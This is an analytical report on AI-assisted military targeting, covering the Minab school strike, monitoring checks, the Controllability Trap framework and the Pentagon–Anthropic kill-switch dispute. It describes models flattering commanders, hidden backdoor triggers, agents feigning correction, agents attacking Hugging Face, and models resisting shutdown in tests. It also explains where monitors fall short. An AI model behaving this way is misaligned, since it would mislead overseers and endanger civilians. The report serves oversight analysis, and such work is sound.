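The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no published evidence shows an AI decided on the strike by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says people make the final decision on what to attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final call at Minab, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that AI's role remains unresolved.

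### From satellite image to approved strike

A target goes through several steps before anyone launches a missile. The table follows the Minab site through those steps and lists what a monitor could have measured at each one.

| Step | What happened to the Minab site | What a monitor could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Images and analysis | Satellite images showed new walls and entrances by 2017, and an analyst noted changes in 2019 | Whether another system holds a note about the same coordinates |
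| Database record | The site kept its military classification | Time since anyone last checked the record |
| Recommendation | The site became a recommended target for the first day | How many separate sources support the recommendation |
| Staff review | Nobody from the civilian-harm team looked at it | Whether each expected review took place |
| Approval | Senior commanders approved it | Time spent on the file, and warnings overridden |
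| Launch | Tomahawks hit the school | Whether the coordinates match the approved target |

The check at launch would have passed, because the coordinates matched a target that commanders had approved. Each later step relied on the same wrong record, so the most useful checks were the early ones.

At least one of those checks existed. CNN's sources said that warnings in the targeting databases marked some Iranian records as outdated, and that commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency". Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* identifies the databases as MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS, which uses AI. According to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), the system required a senior officer's approval to add a flagged site to the strike list. It is unclear whether the staff who expected Maven to flag stale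 data saw these warnings.

### Conditions a monitor can check

A monitor can detect stale data without AI by calculating how long ago each target was last checked. The difficulty in Iran was probably that stale data was so common. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old and that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and six of those 600 were wrong, only one warning in a hundred would point to a wrong target, and a commander in a hurry would soon stop reading them.

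The monitor could be more useful with a narrower condition, such as warning only when the record is old and a public map shows a school or hospital within 100 metres. If 40 targets met that condition and five of them were wrong, one warning in eight would be correct. The Minab school had its own website and was less than 100 yards from the naval base, so this check might have flagged it. The check would miss any site that the map also had wrong.

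The monitor also needs the authority to do more than warn. It could keep a flagged site off the list until someone enters the date of a new image and a second person confirms it. Delay is a fairly safe fallback here because a building will still be there tomorrow, whereas a Patriot crew that holds fire may be hit within seconds. Delay does have a military disadvantage, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

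A software monitor can easily compare each target's coordinates with those on a no-strike list, which records protected places such as schools and hospitals. But if the people who maintain the list rely on the targeting database, the list will omit a school that the database records as a naval facility.

To check whether each claim has a second source, the monitor has to trace the claim back to its origin. Counting documents is not enough, because a document that copied the first source adds no evidence. The Patriot crews had the same problem when nearly everything they knew about a target came from one system.

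Approval speed is measurable too, but easy to misread. Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, but commanders had prepared much of the list earlier, so they did not necessarily spend 86 seconds on each target. A letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists". A monitor would need to record how long each reviewer had each file open. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, 1,000 files take 167 hours, or seven people reading around the clock for a day. An approval after 15 seconds is a clear trigger condition, but having a file open for ten minutes doesn't show that the reviewer read it.

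### Errors that look like normal output

A wrong identification can pass all these checks. Suppose a recent image shows a warehouse, two sources say it stores missiles, no protected site is nearby, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on the file. If the building actually stores food, the file would look the same as one for a correctly identified missile store.

Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%. Testers can measure that rate afterwards by comparing Maven's answers with the truth, but a commander cannot use it to work out which identifications are wrong. A monitor that could pick out the errors would itself need AI to read the image.

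Language models add errors that are even harder to spot. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several in *AI Decision Support Systems* that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced models and that could plausibly affect military ones. A model may learn to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. It may tell commanders what they want to hear, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves well in testing and misidentifies targets only when a hidden trigger appears. Models have also leaned towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure.

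In each of these cases, the output looks like an ordinary list or estimate. If a model estimates two civilian deaths and the right figure is nine, a monitor cannot detect the mistake without making its own estimate. It could instead check the model's estimate against a crude lower limit, such as the number of homes inside the blast radius, but that would catch only large errors.

### Why switching off an adviser is not enough

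Suppose a staff receives a list of 200 recommended targets at dawn. By noon they have assigned missiles, planned refuelling flights and sent the list to an ally. A monitor then finds that an enemy had been feeding the system false data and switches the system off, but the list, the missile assignments and the ally's copy all remain.

If the software recorded where each recommendation came from, planners might find that 30 of the 200 depended on the false data. Rechecking those at half an hour each would take 15 hours. Without the record, planners would have to recheck all 200, which would take 100 hours. Even with the record, removing the 30 bad targets would not restore the plan they would have made without the false data. The bad targets may have pushed others off the list, and planners chose routes and weapons around them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related argument that these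 systems shape a decision before any person enters it.

Switching off the adviser also means that staff must do its work by hand. Preparing proposed target lists used to take hours, but people involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes. If a target takes two hours by hand, 20 analysts working ten-hour days can prepare 100 a day. A commander who has planned for 1,000 a day must accept a much smaller campaign or leave the software on. This constraint is also relevant to the Pentagon's effort to remove Claude from its networks.

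The estimate of 100 a day assumes the analysts still know how to do the work. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments. New analysts may never learn to make them. Regular exercises without the software would show how many targets a staff can still handle, and commanders could treat that number as their fallback state.

The fallback also depends on keeping the staff who carry it out. Before the war, Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Civilian-harm reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and nobody can say whether one would have identified the school.

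### Six failures of military agents

Maven's users still choose what to do with each recommendation. Developers are also building agents from language models. These agents take an instruction in ordinary words, make a plan, use software tools and revise the plan as they go. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) identifies six ways commanders could lose control of such agents and proposes a measure for each.

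| Failure | What goes wrong | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | Agreement between intended and actual meanings on a set of instructions |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but carries on much as before | Actual change in behaviour divided by intended change |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment | Largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in the same claim |
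| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted actions add up to something nobody can undo | A running total of irreversibility points, with a limit |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent falls out of date | Time since the last confirmed update |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to one faulty member until operators lose the whole group | Share of agents that respond and behave coherently |

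Under the irreversibility limit, each action adds between 0 and 1 point to a running total, and the agent must stop and ask once the total reaches a limit the commander has set. If a target report adds 0.5 and the limit is 5, the agent can send ten reports before it needs a person's approval, and no single report would set off an alarm.

Sahoo converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as the Control Quality Score. When the score is above 0.8, the mission continues normally. From 0.6 to 0.8, operators check more often, and from 0.4 to 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. From 0.2 to 0.4, each action needs explicit approval, and below 0.2, the agents switch to a predefined safe behaviour. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the design amounts to a kill switch with several stages. Operators also occasionally send "control probes", small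 harmless corrections that look like routine orders, to test whether the agents still obey.

### The river-crossing scenario

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. The table gives the scores that change most.

| Minute | Event | Correction | Belief | Budget left | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
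| 23 | False sensor data convinces three drones that a valuable target is near | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 28 | The commander tells all drones to ignore it, but one only partly obeys | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's belief and blocks the false source | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 45 | A scheduled check confirms every drone's state | – | – | – | 0.86 |

At minute 28, the disobedient drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. Dividing 0.4 by the required level of 0.6 gives a correction score of 0.67. This is above the alert level of 0.6 for that score, so the restriction to reversible actions comes from the belief score. If the drone had reported the beliefs the commander wanted while continuing to watch the false target, the overall score would have been 0.67 and the drones would not have been restricted. Under Sahoo's stricter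 requirement of 0.9 for large corrections, the same behaviour would score 0.44 and trigger the restriction, so the result depends heavily on whether someone classifies the correction as large.

The recovery to 0.86 at minute 45 also conflicts with the formula. The budget score was 0.71 at minute 33, and spent points are never restored, so the overall score cannot rise that high unless the commander grants a larger budget, which the scenario doesn't mention.

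Sahoo chose these numbers to show how the parts fit together. The paper's stated contributions are the six failures, the framework, the scenario and a comparison with earlier safety research, and none of them is an experiment. The measures are best read as proposals that still need testing, first in simulation and then with real operators.

Minab shows a deeper limit of the belief measure, which detects disagreement between the agent and the operator but cannot show which of them is wrong. If both are 90% confident that a site is a naval base, the gap between them is zero and the score is perfect, even if both are wrong. If an agent had found the analyst's 2019 note and insisted that the building was a school, the gap would have been large. The remedy would have been to reset the agent's belief and rebuild it from approved sources, which included the outdated database.

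Recognizing a failure can also take much longer than the scenario's 15-minute interval between checks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A kill switch would have been useful during the attack, but OpenAI did not know it had a reason to use one until a week later. In tests, some models have disobeyed instructions to allow a shutdown, so designers cannot rely on an agent's cooperation.

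### Whether ordinary checks are enough

People who trust logs, statistical checks and staged approval can cite Minab as evidence. The record was old, the databases showed its age, and an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which implies that verification was feasible. On this view, the error was recognisable, and the remedy is to connect the databases and stop commanders from approving targets despite warnings.

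Some of that work has begun. Central Command has tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added a function that reviews the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. The function's independence depends on what it can read, and it would not have found the 2019 note without access to the separate tool.

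Statistical checks are good at finding widespread faults. Suppose a team thoroughly investigates 50 targets chosen at random from a list of 1,000. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the team has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only ten are wrong, the chance is about 40%, and even a successful check leaves most of the ten on the list. Commanders can therefore use sampling to detect that a system has become unreliable, but they will usually miss a single error, such as a school wrongly listed as a target.

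Logs matter most for agents, because an investigator can follow each step and see where a plan went wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep readable records of a model's reasoning and require them to be faithful. The second requirement is harder to meet, because a model can write a sensible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. A log of actions, such as files opened and messages sent, is more dependable if separate software writes it.

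Staged approval works when the stages bring in different information. Three reviewers who read the same outdated record may all miss the same error. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar complaint about relying on human approval.

Extra stages also take time, and there may not be enough of it when the target is moving rather than a fixed building. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who learns that a target is about to leave and asks the system for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh a higher risk to civilians with little time left to check the system's estimate.

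## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who should be able to turn the AI off

The officers who used Maven could ignore its advice, but the Pentagon did not own Claude, the language model inside it. Anthropic, which made Claude, set conditions on its use. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk, arguing that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this.

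### From contract talks to two court cases

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions led to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

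In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

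On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he signed on 3 March. The talks still continued, and on 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

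Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 9 March it sued in federal court in northern California. It filed the other case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The judges refuse to suspend the second designation |
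| 27 August | California | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges uphold the second designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | D.C. Circuit | The government urges the full court to refuse |

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but the D.C. majority thought the government was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

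The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, while Lin's order still blocks the wider ban. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The request for rehearing still appeared to be pending in early December.

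### What each side said about the switch

Michael made the government's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. US forces would then be relying on a black box that a hostile company controlled.

Michael later gave two examples. In the first, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A crew with one minute to decide, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, could not wait for such a call. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to another supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that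 use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from an advocacy group, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects that commanders cannot make plans that depend on an essential tool if its supplier keeps control over its lawful uses, even if the supplier acts in good faith.

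Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, and that the Pentagon can test each model first, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. In California, the company said that a deployed model does not change by itself and that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also said it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so each update requires training a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

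The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only updates. In later filings, the government said that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that the danger was a new version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned".

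### Which claims anyone has checked

The evidence that Anthropic has no remote switch comes from sworn statements by two of its executives. Government lawyers had good reason to attack those statements but did not rebut them. In the Washington case, the government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This makes the executives' statements credible. But a court can accept an undisputed fact without testing it, and no outside engineers appear to have published an inspection of the classified systems.

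The claim about testing has more support, because the government relied on the same description of its tests in its own filings. Nobody has published results that show how much those tests would catch. Suppose a supplier hid a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million. Testers who tried 10,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 1% chance of setting it off:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

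Poisoned updates are therefore a harder worry to dismiss than the claimed remote switch, but the worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other black-box model. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with military operations or planned to.

The D.C. majority did not require such evidence. It considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges had already suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough.

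### What a supplier can do after delivery

A supplier's power over a model depends mainly on who runs the computers. The table shows typical arrangements, though a contract can change them.

| What the supplier might do | Supplier's own cloud | Government-controlled cloud | Sealed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | Only if the government shares records | No |
| Stop the model at once | Yes | Only if it keeps an account or a licence check | No |
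| Change the model | At any time | Only if the government accepts a new version | Only if the government carries in a new version |
| Train the model to refuse some requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold new versions and support | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the equivalent safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic could enforce its two restrictions only through the contract, for example by complaining, going to court or declining to renew.

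A supplier can enforce a licence by making the software contact the supplier's server regularly for permission to run. The model would then shut down if the supplier refused permission, but also if a cable was cut, like a drone that stops when it loses its signal. This design is therefore unsuitable for a sealed network.

A country that owns the servers does not necessarily control the software updates. Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven on 27 November 2026, and its defence minister said Poland would keep all the servers and data. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this leaves open who updates the software and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave the deal early.

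OpenAI has relied on cloud-only deployment to limit how the Pentagon can use its models. If a model stays in a data centre, nobody can load it onto a drone's own computer, so it is poorly suited to controlling an autonomous weapon under jamming. A cloud model could still choose a target, and other software could pass the coordinates to a missile.

If OpenAI runs any part of the service it provides to the Pentagon, cloud-only deployment may also give it more power to interrupt that service than Anthropic says it had over Claude Gov. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival on the day it announced the deal.

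**Built-in refusals.** Training affects a model wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The D.C. majority cited refusals of this kind. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges thought it reasonable to fear loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

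A built-in refusal falls short as an independent monitor because the AI is checking itself. The AI also often lacks the information to tell whether a request serves an autonomous attack. A request to find vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether an analyst or a weapon will act on the answer. Testers can look for refusals before deployment, but a commander who encounters an unexpected one needs another model or a person who can do the task.

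**Withdrawal of support.** If Anthropic stopped supplying new models, the old one would keep working but fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon would also lose the company's help with faults. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

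### Removing Claude in six months

Some civilian agencies removed Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left by the end of the following week. The Pentagon had six months, which its chief information officer set at 180 days in a memo of 5 March.

Claude was harder to remove from Maven because it did part of the work at several steps. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays a BBC account that data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets. The technology also helped prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

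| Date in 2026 | Stage of the phase-out |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth orders the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months |
| 27 August | The six months end |
| 1 September | The 180 days in the March memo end |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work on classified systems has moved |
| 30 September | A later Pentagon deadline passes |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

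The Pentagon announced the end of the phase-out 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and did not explain the delay. The court order of 26 March may have contributed to it because it blocked Hegseth's directive, although the order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

Accounts conflict on whether Maven had moved off Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But in *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, several people say that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if some units or networks moved later than others. Michael did not say whether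 his 90% counted systems, users or tasks.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude in at least some of this work. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He had argued for removing Claude, so his account is weak evidence that the replacements are as accurate. A former senior defence official told the BBC that other officials had worried about the move.

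Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these models are not "plug and play". The phase-out showed that the Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months, but not whether Maven's users could have worked without any language model, because Claude stayed in use while staff connected the alternatives. The important test, by the definition of separability used for aircraft, would have been to turn Claude off before a replacement was ready.

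The United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth's order, so the Pentagon kept using Claude in combat after calling it a threat to combat operations. The Pentagon's defenders could reply that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than a hypothetical act of sabotage. If so, the Pentagon depended on Claude too heavily to turn it off safely at short notice.

Michael has since called it a mistake to rely on a single model, regardless of who built the model. Having several models ready would help if one supplier withdrew or one model refused a task. But it would not protect against an outdated target record that all the models used.

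### Who should hold the switch

The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's switch is one reason to give the switch to someone else, but every possible holder has weaknesses.

| Holder | Speed | Knows most about | Main incentive | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | The immediate situation | To follow orders and avoid blame | Stopping or continuing one action wrongly |
| Commander | Minutes to hours | The mission and its alternatives | To complete the mission | Leaving a faulty AI on |
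| Independent safety authority | Hours to days | Patterns across many units | To prevent accidents | Blocking useful systems, or yielding to political pressure |
| Supplier | Seconds if connected, otherwise none | The model and its known faults | To protect its revenue, reputation and principles | Stopping every unit at once |

Operators are the obvious people to turn the AI off when a weapon is about to fire. They can act before anyone else knows about the problem, and they may have information that the AI lacks. The Patriot officers who held fire on the second F/A-18 in 2003 are an example. But an operator watching a single screen is unlikely to notice a fault that affects the whole force.

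A commander can judge what the mission would lose without the AI. If Maven both recommends targets and checks them against a no-strike list, switching it off would remove a safeguard along with the danger. The commander is best placed to know whether staff can do that check by hand. Commanders are also accountable for the result. But they want the operation to succeed and may override warnings, as they did before the Minab strike.

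An independent authority can find faults that are too rare for any one unit to recognize. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one of every 2,000 recommendations. A unit that receives 500 recommendations a month would see the error about once every four months and might treat it as bad luck. An authority that collected reports from 40 such units would see about ten cases a month. It could then withdraw the model from all 40 units, as an aviation regulator grounds an aircraft type.

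The authority would need access to classified records and protection from the officials it checks. The Anthropic case shows how easily such a check can lose its independence. Pentagon regulations require the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk before the department excludes a supplier under the law at issue in the California case. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

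The best argument for letting the supplier turn the AI off is that it knows the model better than any of its users. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier may learn from another customer or its own research about a dangerous flaw that no military unit has yet encountered.

That knowledge is a good reason to require the supplier to warn the military quickly, but a weaker reason to let the supplier shut the model down, since the supplier cannot see what the model is doing at that moment or who would be in danger if it stopped. A single remote switch for all users would also be a valuable target for an enemy who could steal or imitate the stop command.

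The military could instead divide the power to stop an AI according to how much each decision would affect. An operator could stop one action, a commander could turn off the AI for a mission, and the safety authority could withdraw a model from every unit. The supplier would report faults and could refuse to sell new versions, but could not remotely control versions already in use. This would resolve the Pentagon's original objection, though the military would still have to test new versions for refusals and hidden triggers.

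A kill switch would not replace Anthropic's restriction on surveillance, which was meant to limit how people use a model that is working properly. An operator or commander under orders to search Americans' data would have no malfunction to report and little reason to turn the model off. A supplier can refuse to take part, as Anthropic did, but the Pentagon can then buy from a company that accepts all lawful uses. The limits on surveillance would then depend on what Congress makes unlawful and what the courts enforce.

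## What military rules require: deactivation, termination and human override

Anthropic's restrictions on Claude were terms of a contract, so the Pentagon could avoid them by changing supplier. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the Pentagon's own rules on stopping an AI weapon. It applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further input once activated, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

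That phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further operator input, and much of the text explains how officials may approve such weapons. Yet a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

### The directive and the three requirements

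Five passages in the directive deal with stopping a weapon or noticing that something has gone wrong.

| Passage | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on engagements | The weapon finishes within the time and area that the commander and operator intend, or else stops or asks the operator | How large the limits are, and which component detects a breach |
| Operator controls | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions, and feedback on the system's status | Whether the rest of the system still works afterwards |
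| "Governable" principle | The ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour | Who detects the behaviour, and what counts as unintended |
| Definition of operator-supervised weapons | The operator can end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur | How much damage is unacceptable, and how long the operator has |
| Monitoring regime | The military looks for changes in environment, data and use that could cause failures | How to stop a weapon that is already failing |

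The limits on time and area come closest to trigger conditions. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a ten-kilometre square for 20 minutes. A clock and a position receiver can check both limits. But the directive only requires the weapon to act consistently with the commander's and operator's intentions, and nobody has to state them in numbers. If the order was to attack "around the crossroads", a monitor would have no exact boundary to check. "Unintended behavior" is even less useful as a trigger condition, because it includes errors that look like normal output.

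The directive does not require an independent monitor. A weapon that cannot stay within its limits must itself end the engagement or ask the operator, but the directive does not specify which component must detect the problem. Designers could assign detection to the same software that chooses the route and the target, in which case one fault could both cause the breach and hide it. Similarly, the governable principle calls for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" but does not specify whether the AI, a separate device or a person should have that ability.

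The directive addresses independence only indirectly, by requiring system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E. Under that standard, independent protections can reduce the amount of software checking, so programme managers have a reason to add a monitor but no duty to do so. The directive also requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. A monitor that uses no AI would be one of those elements, so the Pentagon could write testable requirements for such monitors without changing the directive.

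Before a weapon enters service, officials must confirm that it has a "monitoring regime" to show when conditions have changed enough to require new tests, for example after an army moves a targeting system from a temperate zone to a desert. The regime works over weeks or months. It does not monitor the weapon during an attack and could not stop a missile on its way to the wrong target.

The directive only partly addresses separability. It refers to deactivating system "functions", so operators might be able to switch off target selection and keep the radar. But it does not require that the rest of the weapon keep working, or that designers choose a fallback state. An aircraft that needs its AI to stay in the air could meet the deactivation rule with a clearly labelled off switch, even if using the switch would make the aircraft crash. Reviewers might object under the general duty to minimise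 the consequences of failures, but the directive does not require them to test for this problem.

The rules for displays are more specific and require a weapon's interface to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself. According to Hawley, the Patriot tactical director on 2 April 2003 did not realise that readying the launchers would also make them fire. A display that met this rule should have shown him that they would.

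### Which systems the directive covers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The reviewers first check that the design meets the rule on ending engagements, and later check that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon. Some weapons do not go through this review, and others are not covered by the directive. The table applies the rules to systems like those in the earlier cases, as if the United States fielded all of them.

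| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for its own targets | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Drone with target lock | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Air-defence battery that protects a base in automatic mode under an operator's supervision | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
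| Targeting software such as Maven | Apparently not, because it only advises | No |
| AI agents for cyber operations | No | No |
| Land mine with a self-destruct timer | No | No |

The air-defence battery does not need senior review because the exemption depends on what the military intends to shoot at. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. The Patriot crews of 2003 intended to shoot at missiles, but two of their targets were aircraft with people on board. Reviewing closely how the system distinguished missiles from aircraft might have helped, yet a new system of the same kind would not need senior review. It would still have to meet the design rules and go through ordinary testing.

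Several of the excluded categories can produce high-consequence failures. An unarmed drone can cross a border and start a confrontation, and targeting software can put a school on a strike list. Even if the directive covered Maven, its central concept might not fit the Minab strike. The directive aims to prevent an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Commanders intended to hit that building, but wrongly believed it was a military site.

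The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't extend to the design rules, so a weapon rushed into service would still need clear procedures for deactivation, but senior officials would no longer have to check those procedures in advance.

### Orders to rewrite the directive

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, the condition Anthropic refused. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

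In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. When AI starts the action, the human supervisor becomes the monitor, a role in which the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked independent information.

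On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week later to object to the speed. Gallego (2026) quotes the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting software's recommendations. He also warns that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians or allies, so that the country hosting US forces restricts access to its bases or airspace. An independent monitor might limit this danger, but only if the deception did not fool the monitor too.

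The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revision of the 2023 directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have changed its policy without publishing the change, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

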